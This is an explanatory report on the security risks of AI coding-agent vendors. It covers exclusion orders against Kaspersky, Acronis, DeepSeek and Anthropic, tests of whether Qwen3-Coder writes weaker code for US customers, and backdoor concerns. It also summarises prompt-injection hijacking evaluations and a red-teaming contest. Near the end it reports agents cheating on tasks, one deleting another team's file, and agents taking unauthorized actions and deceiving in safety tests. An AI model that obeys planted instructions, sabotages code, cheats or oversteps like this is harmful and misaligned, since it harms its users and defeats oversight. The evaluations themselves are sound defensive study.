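Tests of newer models gave mixed results. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. When the prompt described the user as working for the US government, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. Code from two other Chinese models became slightly or moderately less secure, Kimi K2.5's did not, and Claude's became more secure. Booz Allen describes the flaws as well hidden, which is consistent with sabotage, but says it has no proof that anyone introduced them intentionally.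 The company is a US defence contractor that wants Chinese models banned from government work. Its prompts also follow the same pattern as CrowdStrike's, so any weakness in that design would affect both tests.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) bears more directly on intent. Luria's company, Hirundo, found that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026) gives the underlying rates as 70% and 59%. The gap disappeared when Hirundo altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment, and the model still built working apps as often as before on ten other tasks.

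That favours the side-effect explanation, because sabotage trained in separately would more likely have survived. It isn't conclusive, since a deliberate rule might rely on the same learned associations, and Hirundo sells this kind of modification. The 59% should worry a buyer more than the gap does, because most of the apps were hackable whoever the customer was.

The flaws are equally dangerous to a company using such a model either way, and the usual code checks apply in both cases. The company can also repeat CrowdStrike's test with its own name, country and industry in the prompt. Reliably detecting a rise from 19% to 27% would take about 420 answers with those details and 420 without, which would cost little. CrowdStrike also advises testing an agent in the environment where it will work instead of relying on general benchmarks. Having a model from another developer review the code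 would help too, if the two models aren't built on the same base model.

### Has anyone shown a vendor's backdoor?

Nobody has publicly shown that a vendor planted a backdoor in a widely used model. Researchers planted the working backdoors described here to study them, and there is no proof that the political effects in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder were intentional.

After a Qwen model tried to upload something to a server in Beijing, many people wondered whether it had a backdoor. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes how the security company replayed the moment 64 times. Replaying is a sensible check because a planted trigger should produce the same act repeatedly, while a confused agent's behaviour is likely to vary. But a model can also make the same mistake every time, so a consistent result wouldn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor.

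The lack of a proven case is only modestly reassuring because detection methods miss so much. It is more reassuring for open-weight models, which thousands of researchers can examine. A vendor that put a backdoor in one could not recall the copies, and someone might find it years later.

A vendor that also runs the harness or hosts the model has easier ways to attack a customer than hiding a backdoor in the weights. It could send one company a malicious update or an altered reply and stop the next day. A backdoor is most useful to someone without that access, such as an outsider who poisons training data or a developer whose customers run the model on their own servers.

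## Which agent vendors have been excluded by government order or because of their country?

Governments have excluded vendors without first proving that they had done harm, usually because the vendor's software has deep access to a machine and a hostile state could make the vendor misuse it. The United States has acted against Russian and Chinese companies for this reason. In 2026 it also used supply-chain laws against Anthropic, an American company. That same year, Alibaba and the Chinese authorities acted against Anthropic's Claude Code.

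| Vendor or product | Who excluded it | When | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky (Russia) | US Department of Homeland Security, then Congress | From September 2017 | Civilian agencies, then the whole federal government |
| Acronis (Switzerland) | US Director of National Intelligence | July 2025 | Intelligence agencies |
| Anthropic (United States) | The US president and the Pentagon | February and March 2026 | Federal agencies and military contractors |
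| Claude Code (United States) | Alibaba and Chinese authorities | Alibaba from 10 July 2026 | Alibaba's staff and state firms |
| DeepSeek (China) | US Department of Homeland Security | July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies |

### How an antivirus ban became a standing law

Antivirus software needs much of the same access as an agent. It can open almost every file on the machine, it sends suspicious ones to the vendor, and it updates itself, often several times a day. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave civilian agencies 30 days to find any products of the Moscow company Kaspersky on their systems and 90 days to begin removing them. DHS worried that the Russian government could exploit this access with or without the company's help. It cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the state demand assistance. Kaspersky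 denied helping any government to spy.

Congress soon extended the ban to the whole federal government. Kaspersky sued, arguing that lawmakers had punished it without a trial, and lost on appeal in November 2018. The court reasoned that Congress had acted to protect government networks, not to punish the company.

Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 to that episode. The Act replaced one-off bans with a standing procedure, run by a council of officials from several agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes much of the sequence:

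1. A federal agency or an outsider refers a supplier or product to the council as a possible national security risk.
2. The council reviews public and non-public information. It may then recommend exclusion, which stops new purchases, or removal, which takes out what agencies have already installed.
3. The company receives a notice and has 30 days to respond.
4. One of three officials decides whether to issue an order. The homeland security secretary covers civilian agencies, the defense secretary covers the military, and the director of national intelligence covers the intelligence agencies.
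5. A company that objects can take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington.

The government published its first exclusion order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) almost seven years after the law passed. The order covers Acronis, which PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes as a Swiss-based cybersecurity company. It took effect on 11 July 2025 and has no end date. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence posted it on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, on 18 September, 69 days after it took effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

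The entry covers Acronis and all its subsidiaries and affiliates. The text reproduced in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* refers to information given to Acronis in the notice but doesn't disclose it. A private company that uses Acronis therefore knows that American intelligence agencies distrust the product but can't judge whether their reason applies to the company.

These orders also reach some private firms through their government contracts. PilieroMazza explains that a standard clause bars contractors from supplying a prohibited product or using one to perform the contract, and requires them to check SAM.gov for new orders. According to the National Law Review, contractors could only guess what counts as "use" until the officials who write procurement rules addressed the question. For example, if a contractor's accounts department backs up its files with Acronis, it is debatable whether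 the firm is using Acronis to perform an intelligence contract.

### The DeepSeek order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 against Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and its affiliates after the council recommended it. DHS published a notice of the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October 2026 (notice 2026-21447).

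Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) sets out the grounds that DHS gave:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the legal system gives cyber and intelligence agencies "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure.
- Opening an account on a service that DeepSeek hosts gives the company personal information, and DeepSeek may also track users by the characteristics of their devices.
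- Prompts from government employees or vendors may carry sensitive data to China, where it could yield "actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs".
- The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities.
- Outside researchers found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

Among its sources, DHS cites DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and an analysis of the app by the security company NowSecure. The published order reports no confirmed breach, as EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) points out. Only the claim about malware and vulnerabilities in the models would apply to a copy of DeepSeek's weights running on an American company's servers. The other grounds all concern DeepSeek's own servers, accounts or app. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal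 civilian agencies*, observes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too. (Whether the stated grounds hold up is a separate question.)

The order requires agencies to exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including lists of approved products and online government marketplaces. Agencies must also remove products already in their systems, including "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception. Both requirements took effect as soon as DHS issued the order.

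The order binds only federal civilian agencies, and it exempts their national security systems and the systems that hold the most tightly restricted intelligence. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, notes that a law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

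An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing, giving a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and any other way of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, then approves or refuses the request. Johnson reads the rule as requiring agencies to apply 60 days in advance, but Bot Mutiny quotes it as "within 60 days of the issuance of this order", which sets a deadline. Counted from the order's listed date of 24 July, that deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order.

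Johnson reports that Mullin's letter ordered the exclusion on 26 June, but the signed order gives 24 July as its original release date. EconoTimes found no explanation for the discrepancy. Agencies presumably received the order directly and had time to apply for an exception. Their suppliers may have learned of it only from the October notice, so a company selling a DeepSeek-based tool could have lost its chance to help a customer argue for one.

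While removal is under way, DHS encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, log more activity and tighten controls on outgoing data. Mullin also encouraged agencies that had used DeepSeek to strengthen their defences in case it had already compromised their networks. These measures are voluntary. The order does not estimate the cost. The secretary must review the order within a year and annually after that.

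DeepSeek is the only developer the order names. The order doesn't cite the September advisory that accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models. A civilian agency could therefore replace DeepSeek with an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi without breaching this order.

### What counts as "developed using DeepSeek implementations"?

The phrase matters more to agent buyers than the rest of the order, because few agencies would buy a coding agent directly from DeepSeek. They are more likely to have an American product that contains a DeepSeek model. DHS doesn't define the phrase in the order. It could cover only products that run a DeepSeek model, or anything that DeepSeek's work helped to make.

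| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that sends prompts to DeepSeek's servers | Covered | Covered |
| An agent that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American host | Covered | Covered |
| A harness that offers DeepSeek in its menu of models | Covered if someone selects it | Covered |
| A model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers | Not covered | Covered |
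| A model that copies the published design of a DeepSeek model | Not covered | Possibly covered |
| Ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code | Not covered | Covered |

The lower rows could matter in practice. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 models follow the design of DeepSeek's V3. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so the broadest reading could cover an American product whose makers never used DeepSeek's weights. DHS probably didn't intend this, since a published design can't send anyone's prompts to China. It is less clear whether DHS meant to cover programmers' use of DeepSeek. Code written with a model's help could contain flaws the model introduced, but hardly any supplier could prove that none of its programmers had ever used DeepSeek.

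The clearest practical problem is that harnesses such as Cursor let users switch models, so the same installed program may comply with one model selected and not with another. An agency would need to lock the list of models through an administrator or use network rules to block unapproved hosts. Neither measure helps if a supplier sells a product under its own name without disclosing the base model. Udinmwen regards these third-party products as a major tracking challenge for agencies.

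As Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes describe the order, it bans agencies from buying only the products of DeepSeek and its affiliates, but the duty to remove also covers some other companies' products. Read literally, the order would let an agency buy one of those other products and then require the agency to remove it, though a sensible purchasing officer would refuse it. The contract clause that caused trouble after the Acronis order could extend this uncertainty to contractors for civilian agencies, because it applies to them when DHS issues an order under the 2018 Act.

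Until DHS clarifies the phrase, a supplier's safest course is to state in writing which base models its product uses, who hosts them and whether customers can switch to others. This wouldn't settle whether the broad reading is correct, but it would give an agency's security staff information they can act on.

### Other limits on DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of its R1 model becoming famous in January 2025, but DHS was slower. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes executive restrictions in Texas, New York and Virginia, along with bills in Georgia and Kansas that would also have covered other Chinese models. Some federal bodies, including the Department of Commerce, blocked DeepSeek at their own discretion.

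Virginia's order of 11 February 2025 is typical. It banned DeepSeek on devices and networks owned by the state government, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The governor cited possible access by the Chinese government and studies that found unencrypted data transmission and a failure to block harmful prompts. Such an order works well against an app on an employee's phone but does much less about a supplier that runs DeepSeek's weights inside its own product. DHS tries to close this gap with its phrase about third-party products.

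Outside the United States:

- Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italian users' data.
- Taiwan told its government agencies not to use DeepSeek, and Australia ordered it off government devices, both within about a week of the Italian decision.
- South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025 and let them resume in April.
- The Czech Republic banned DeepSeek's products from public administration in July 2025.

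Italy and South Korea acted as privacy regulators on behalf of the public, so a company could in principle satisfy them by changing how it handles data, as the South Korean case shows. The other governments were deciding what to allow on their own machines, and DeepSeek would still be a Chinese company even if it changed its privacy policy.

Congress is considering a rule based entirely on origin. A bipartisan group introduced a bill in 2025 to bar Chinese AI from federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, welcomed the DeepSeek order and said his No Adversarial AI Act would extend it to all models from foreign adversaries, as quoted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT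 Systems* (2026). Under such a law, officials would have to decide what makes a model Chinese instead of assessing each company. The proposal to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models raises the same question.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to the DeepSeek order, saying that China opposed "overstretching" national security and would protect its companies' rights (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). By then, Chinese organizations also had an exclusion in place.

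### Claude Code in China

Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China. In September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve. Developers in China have used Claude anyway, often through resellers who open accounts elsewhere and relay the traffic. Anthropic also has reason to look for such accounts because they can be used for distillation. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for that purpose.

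In summer 2026, a dispute arose over code in Claude Code that identified users linked to China. Anthropic said the code was an experiment to counter resellers and distillation. Alibaba banned Claude Code from 10 July and steered staff to its own coding agent, Qoder. China's national vulnerability database issued an alert describing the code as a "back door", and the authorities sent directives to state firms.

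The code exists and its purpose is to recognize China-linked users, both of which Anthropic accepts in its explanation. The explanation is plausible, since a company trying to block resellers has to work out who is behind an account. The harness is a convenient place to do this because any program running under a developer's account can read the computer's time zone and language settings and the address to which it sends prompts. However, these signs would also flag a Chinese engineer working in Singapore.

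The label "back door" overstates those facts. In ordinary security usage, a back door lets someone get into a system or control it while avoiding the normal checks. Code that recognizes a type of user does neither. Anthropic also would not need a back door to read a Chinese customer's source code, because that code already reaches its servers as Claude works. The label fits slightly better in the sense used for a model with a hidden trigger, since the code singled out some users. It would be apt if the code had also changed the commands those users received, or collected files that the developer had not asked Claude to read, but identifying users is not evidence that it did either.

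Still, Chinese buyers had a reasonable complaint. A vendor had used a program with full access to developers' machines to sort customers by their links to a country, apparently without announcing it. A harness that can identify its users could also treat some of them differently, and they would have trouble noticing. Any harness that updates itself, including Qoder, could do the same.

Alibaba's motives were also mixed. The ban served its product strategy as well as its security, because its Qoder competes with Claude Code, as Amazon's Kiro does. Johnson lists Alibaba among the Chinese developers accused of illegally distilling American models, which would give it another reason to dislike code meant to catch distillation. Anthropic's terms already forbade Alibaba to use Claude, so the company was banning something its staff should not have been able to get.

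A buyer elsewhere can usefully run a network proxy that decrypts traffic, compare what the harness sends with what the vendor says it sends, and repeat the comparison after updates. The proxy wouldn't have caught code that only recorded the result inside a normal-looking request, so it's also worth having a contract term that requires the vendor to disclose any code that identifies or classifies users.

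### An American vendor as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued for months over Anthropic's restrictions on how Claude could be used, according to Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier deciding which lawful missions to support.

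On 27 February 2026 President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products at once, but the directive gave the Pentagon and some other users six months to phase Claude out (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 March Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed that the company had received a letter designating it a supply-chain risk to national security. Other agencies followed, including the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing.

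The Pentagon relied on two laws. One is a military procurement law that defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The other, created by the 2018 Act that followed the Kaspersky ban, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases without a recommendation from the council. Its definition of the risk covers "any person", not only an adversary, which makes it easier to apply to an American company that nobody accuses of working for a foreign state.

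Anthropic challenged both designations in court in March. It argued that the government was punishing it for stating its views in public, and that Congress had written these laws to address sabotage, not disagreements over contract terms. The government argued that refusing terms is conduct, not protected speech. It also raised the concern that a vendor with strong objections to a mission might disable its model or change the model's behavior during an operation. Anthropic answered that it could not switch off or alter a model once it was running on the military's own classified systems.

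In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's directive and the designation under the military law, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during a conflict than to the financial harm to one company.

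That division continued when a court ruled against one designation in August 2026 and an appeals panel upheld the other, by two votes to one, on 25 September. Anthropic could therefore say that a court had found the government in the wrong, but it formally remained a supply-chain risk. A split result does little to help a supplier, because a purchasing officer needs only one valid designation to turn it away.

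The consequences for contractors depend on a designation's scope. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the measure, he said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law could restrict only the use of Claude in work on military contracts. An aircraft manufacturer whose developers use Claude Code on both civilian and military projects would have to cancel its subscription under Hegseth's interpretation, but under Anthropic's it would only have to keep the agent out of the military projects. Polsinelli advised contractors to find out immediately where they used Anthropic's technology and to prepare contingency plans.

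The government's worry about a vendor changing its model also applies outside the lawsuit. The military ran Claude on its own isolated systems, but most customers send prompts to a hosted model that the vendor can change or withdraw at any time, subject to the contract. A hospital or a bank is unlikely to ask for uses that Anthropic forbids, but it should know which uses the vendor's policy excludes and who decides whether a request violates it.

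### When a vendor or its government withdraws access

An exclusion order requires customers to stop using a product, but customers can also lose access to one they want to keep if the vendor or a government cuts them off. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in July 2024, and Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 had a similar effect on Chinese-owned companies based elsewhere. Both vendors made these decisions themselves.

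Sanctions can also cut customers off from a vendor when they have done nothing that their own country forbids. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft, an American company, suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had imposed those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. A company that records only its vendor's home country would miss this risk, because a large vendor has to obey the law in every market where it operates.

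In the case closest to AI agents, news outlets reported in 2026 that Anthropic suspended its top models after a US export-control order. Export controls let the US government restrict who may receive American technology, even in friendly countries. The vendor must comply with such an order whatever it has promised in a contract. The customer usually has no part in the decision and may get no warning.

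Chinese models carry a comparable risk. Chan reports that in October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. A Chinese rule can't recall weights that a company has already downloaded, but it could keep later versions from foreign users. How quickly a withdrawal affects a company therefore depends on who hosts the model.

| Setup | If the model's developer must stop serving the customer | If the harness vendor must stop |
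|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude on Anthropic's servers | Work stops at once | Same company, so the same result |
| Codex with Qwen on the customer's own servers | The installed model keeps working, without new versions | The installed harness may keep working, without security fixes |
| Cursor with a model on another company's host | That model disappears from the menu, and others may remain | The whole product may stop |

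Losing updates can be as serious as losing the model. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States, not just the government, and allowed updates only until 29 September. Kaspersky then replaced its program on many American customers' computers with another company's antivirus, UltraAV. It did this to keep them protected, but some complained that nobody had asked them. Kaspersky could make the switch because its updates already had permission to install software, as a self-updating harness does.

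Government deadlines for dropping a vendor have varied widely. The Pentagon had six months to stop using Claude, and the 2017 directive gave agencies 90 days to begin removing Kaspersky. DHS wanted DeepSeek removed immediately. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take up to six months, which suggests that an immediate deadline is realistic only for a standalone tool that people can simply stop using.

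A company can switch vendors faster if it has already tested a second model with its harness and keeps its instructions, skills and permission rules in files that another harness could read. The second model should come from a different developer and, ideally, a different jurisdiction, because a single export-control order could cover two American hosted models.

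## Does a vendor's nationality predict the risk?

Most private companies don't have to follow government exclusion orders, so they must decide for themselves whether a vendor's country matters. That depends on the risk. A country's laws affect who can demand a customer's source code, but they have little to do with whether a model follows instructions hidden in a README.

### What a state can demand of its companies

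China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, and Chinese officials deny that they ask companies to install back doors or collect data abroad. But a Chinese company that thought a demand was unlawful could not challenge it in an independent court.

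A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies that make network products to report a security flaw in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it, and bars anyone from sharing an unpublished flaw with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. If the rule covers an agent's harness, Chinese officials could learn of a flaw in it before customers have a fix. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months, after Alibaba had told the maintainers of a widely used program about a severe flaw without promptly telling the ministry. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule might let parts of the Chinese government stockpile flaws for use as weapons.

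American law has some of the same features when seen from Europe or China. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can obtain data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, has allowed the government to make American communications companies hand over foreigners' messages without a separate warrant for each person. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because of section 702, and a replacement followed in 2023. In June 2025 an executive of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without French consent, though he said it had not happened.

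American companies can fight such demands in court and in public. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused and argued its case in the press, and the FBI dropped the matter after finding another way in. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same. But democracies also make secret demands. In early 2025 the British government ordered Apple to give it access to customers' encrypted backups. British law forbade Apple to reveal the order, and the public learned of it from a leak.

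### The case for an origin rule

An origin rule admits or excludes a vendor based on its country. The best justification for such a rule is that no audit can find a secret demand from an intelligence service. Honest staff and a spotless SOC 2 report have no bearing on what the service will ask for next year, and the vendor may not be allowed to tell its customers. The buyer can, however, observe which country is able to make such a demand.

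From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. They rigged the machines so they could read the messages. The governments had their own security experts, but most used the machines for decades without discovering this. A company with one security engineer is unlikely to do better at detecting tampering by a competent state.

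A state's misuse of a vendor it controlled would be worse than ordinary crime because of its timing. Criminals attack vendors throughout the year, mostly for money, but a state would be most tempted to act in a crisis, against many customers at once, when their other suppliers might be failing too.

A simple rule is also quick to apply. A purchasing clerk can look up a company's owner in an hour, while testing an agent well takes specialists several weeks, and a firm with 40 staff will never do it. A salesperson can't talk the clerk out of the answer. For a government with thousands of purchasing officers of varying skill, a rule that is right most of the time may work better than a detailed assessment that most of them would do badly.

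### The case against

Crypto AG is an awkward example for supporters of origin rules, because buyers chose its machines partly for Swiss neutrality. A government that excluded American and German suppliers could still have bought them. A state that wants to reach careful customers has good reason to work through a vendor from a country they trust.

A hostile government can also break into a vendor in a trusted country. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network software many US federal agencies used, and about 18,000 customers installed it. A rule against Russian software would not have protected those agencies. Most of the vendors in the publicly known compromises of agent tools were American, but those incidents are too few and too unevenly reported to yield a rate for any country. A buyer that relies on nationality may also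 check approved vendors less carefully, even though it runs their software on its machines.

Opponents also point out that self-hosting removes much of the danger. If a German company runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, the only remaining risk from the developer is what it trained into the weights. A ban based on the developer's country treats this the same as sending source code to a server in Hangzhou.

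A rule against foreign vendors isn't always easy to apply, because products don't always have a clear nationality. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, combined weights from Beijing with mostly American training and an American host. The rule's effect also depends on the buyer's country. An American firm that excludes foreign vendors can still choose from most of the leading agents, while a Brazilian firm would have almost none.

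The two sides are partly arguing about different risks. Supporters of origin rules worry mostly about secret orders, which are rare and invisible, while opponents worry mostly about careless engineering and models that are easily tricked, which are common and which buyers can test for. Tests of hijacking and misbehaviour are therefore directly relevant to the opponents' concern but hardly relevant to the supporters'.

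### Government hijacking tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, has compared how easily attackers can hijack Chinese and American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) gives the first results. It reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

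DeepSeek has since replaced the models these figures describe. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a different result for a newer Chinese model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office and planted attacks in its emails, calendar entries and documents. For each of four malicious goals and each hiding place, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on a set of practice scenarios and used the best one in the real test, where GLM-5.2 was never hijacked.

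Public attacks are a fairly easy test because developers can train against them, so CAISI also used an automated system that keeps writing new attacks for a specific model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models in the comparison but fewer than the closed American models. This evidence is weaker than the first result because it covers only one malicious goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs. CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

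Anyone who concluded from the 2025 test that Chinese models fall for planted instructions would have been wrong about GLM-5.2 nine months later. A gap remains between GLM-5.2 and the closed American models, but there are three reasons not to read it as a national difference.

**Safeguards.** CAISI tested the American models in the form that the public uses, with system-level safeguards switched on. These are filters and classifiers that the vendor runs around the model. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding any such safeguards. The comparison is fair to a company that is choosing between a hosted American product and a self-hosted Chinese one, since this is how each would arrive. But it can't show whether the American models resisted attacks because of their training or because of the filters around them. (Some of those classifiers look for biological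 or hacking requests and may do nothing against hijacking, which makes the size of the effect hard to guess.)

The American models in these security tests were all closed and the Chinese ones were all open-weight, so the results can't separate the effect of nationality from the effect of open weights. A closed vendor can respond to a new attack the same week, but an open-weight developer can't patch copies that customers have already downloaded.

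CAISI, which tested DeepSeek's models, is part of the US Commerce Department, and the president's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and the security risks of "adversaries' AI systems". When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI hadn't tested French or Korean models, so the results don't support that claim about them.

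I would not put much weight on the idea that CAISI's staff skew their measurements.

For its later test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing any results, and it published the favourable findings on GLM-5.2. An agency's interests are more likely to affect which models it examines and what officials say about the results. A tester from a second country helps a little. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI in July 2026, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers how well the model attacks other systems, not how well it resists hijacking. British testers have also criticized American products. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that a UK evaluation found agents running on both companies'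 models taking unauthorized actions online.

In July 2025, CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, one model fell into the "controllable" risk category, three into low risk and nine into medium risk. CAICT has kept most of its results anonymous, so buyers can't use them to choose a model. Still, a Chinese tester with no wish to embarrass Chinese companies found marked differences among models from one country.

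### A contest in which attackers beat every model

The fairest comparison so far comes from a public contest with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final answer. The organizers gave each model a random name for each participant, so nobody could choose a target by its maker.

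The attackers hijacked every model at least once. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. Both models are American, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell between them at 4.8%. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same score on a standard test of scientific knowledge, so general ability doesn't explain the gap between them either. Dziemian and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to the model's family and how its developer trained it.

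They then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, plus two that had not been in the contest. The table gives their reported results for seven of these set-ups.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Attacks that worked in the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | China | Open | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | United States | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | Closed | 45% |
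| Kimi K2, without reasoning first | China | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | China | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | Closed | 2.5% |

A buyer who picked the American model from a random pair in this table would often do better, mainly because of Claude and the newer Gemini, but would sometimes pick Nova over Kimi. Google cut its rate from 45% to 16% between two versions of Gemini, a bigger change than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and either version of Kimi. The newer Gemini had a small advantage because none of the attacks in the set had been written for it.

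The percentages exaggerate the danger in everyday use, because attackers in the contest could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and the re-run used only attacks that had already succeeded at least once. Dziemian and colleagues call the contest's rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The ranking of the models is more useful to a buyer than the percentages.

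Several people who wrote up the contest work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or CAISI, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did well. But the random names make favouritism by the attackers unlikely. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also concludes, without reference to nationality, that models differ sharply and that comparative tests can help users choose among them.

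### Cheating by agents, December 2026

Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, also measures how often agents misbehave when no attacker is trying to hijack them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched at the start of December 2026, includes a test of how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to free up space in a shared storage area, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This is close to the overstepping that worries buyers.

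| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google (US) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (US) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Developers in the US and China | 16.6% to 44.1% |
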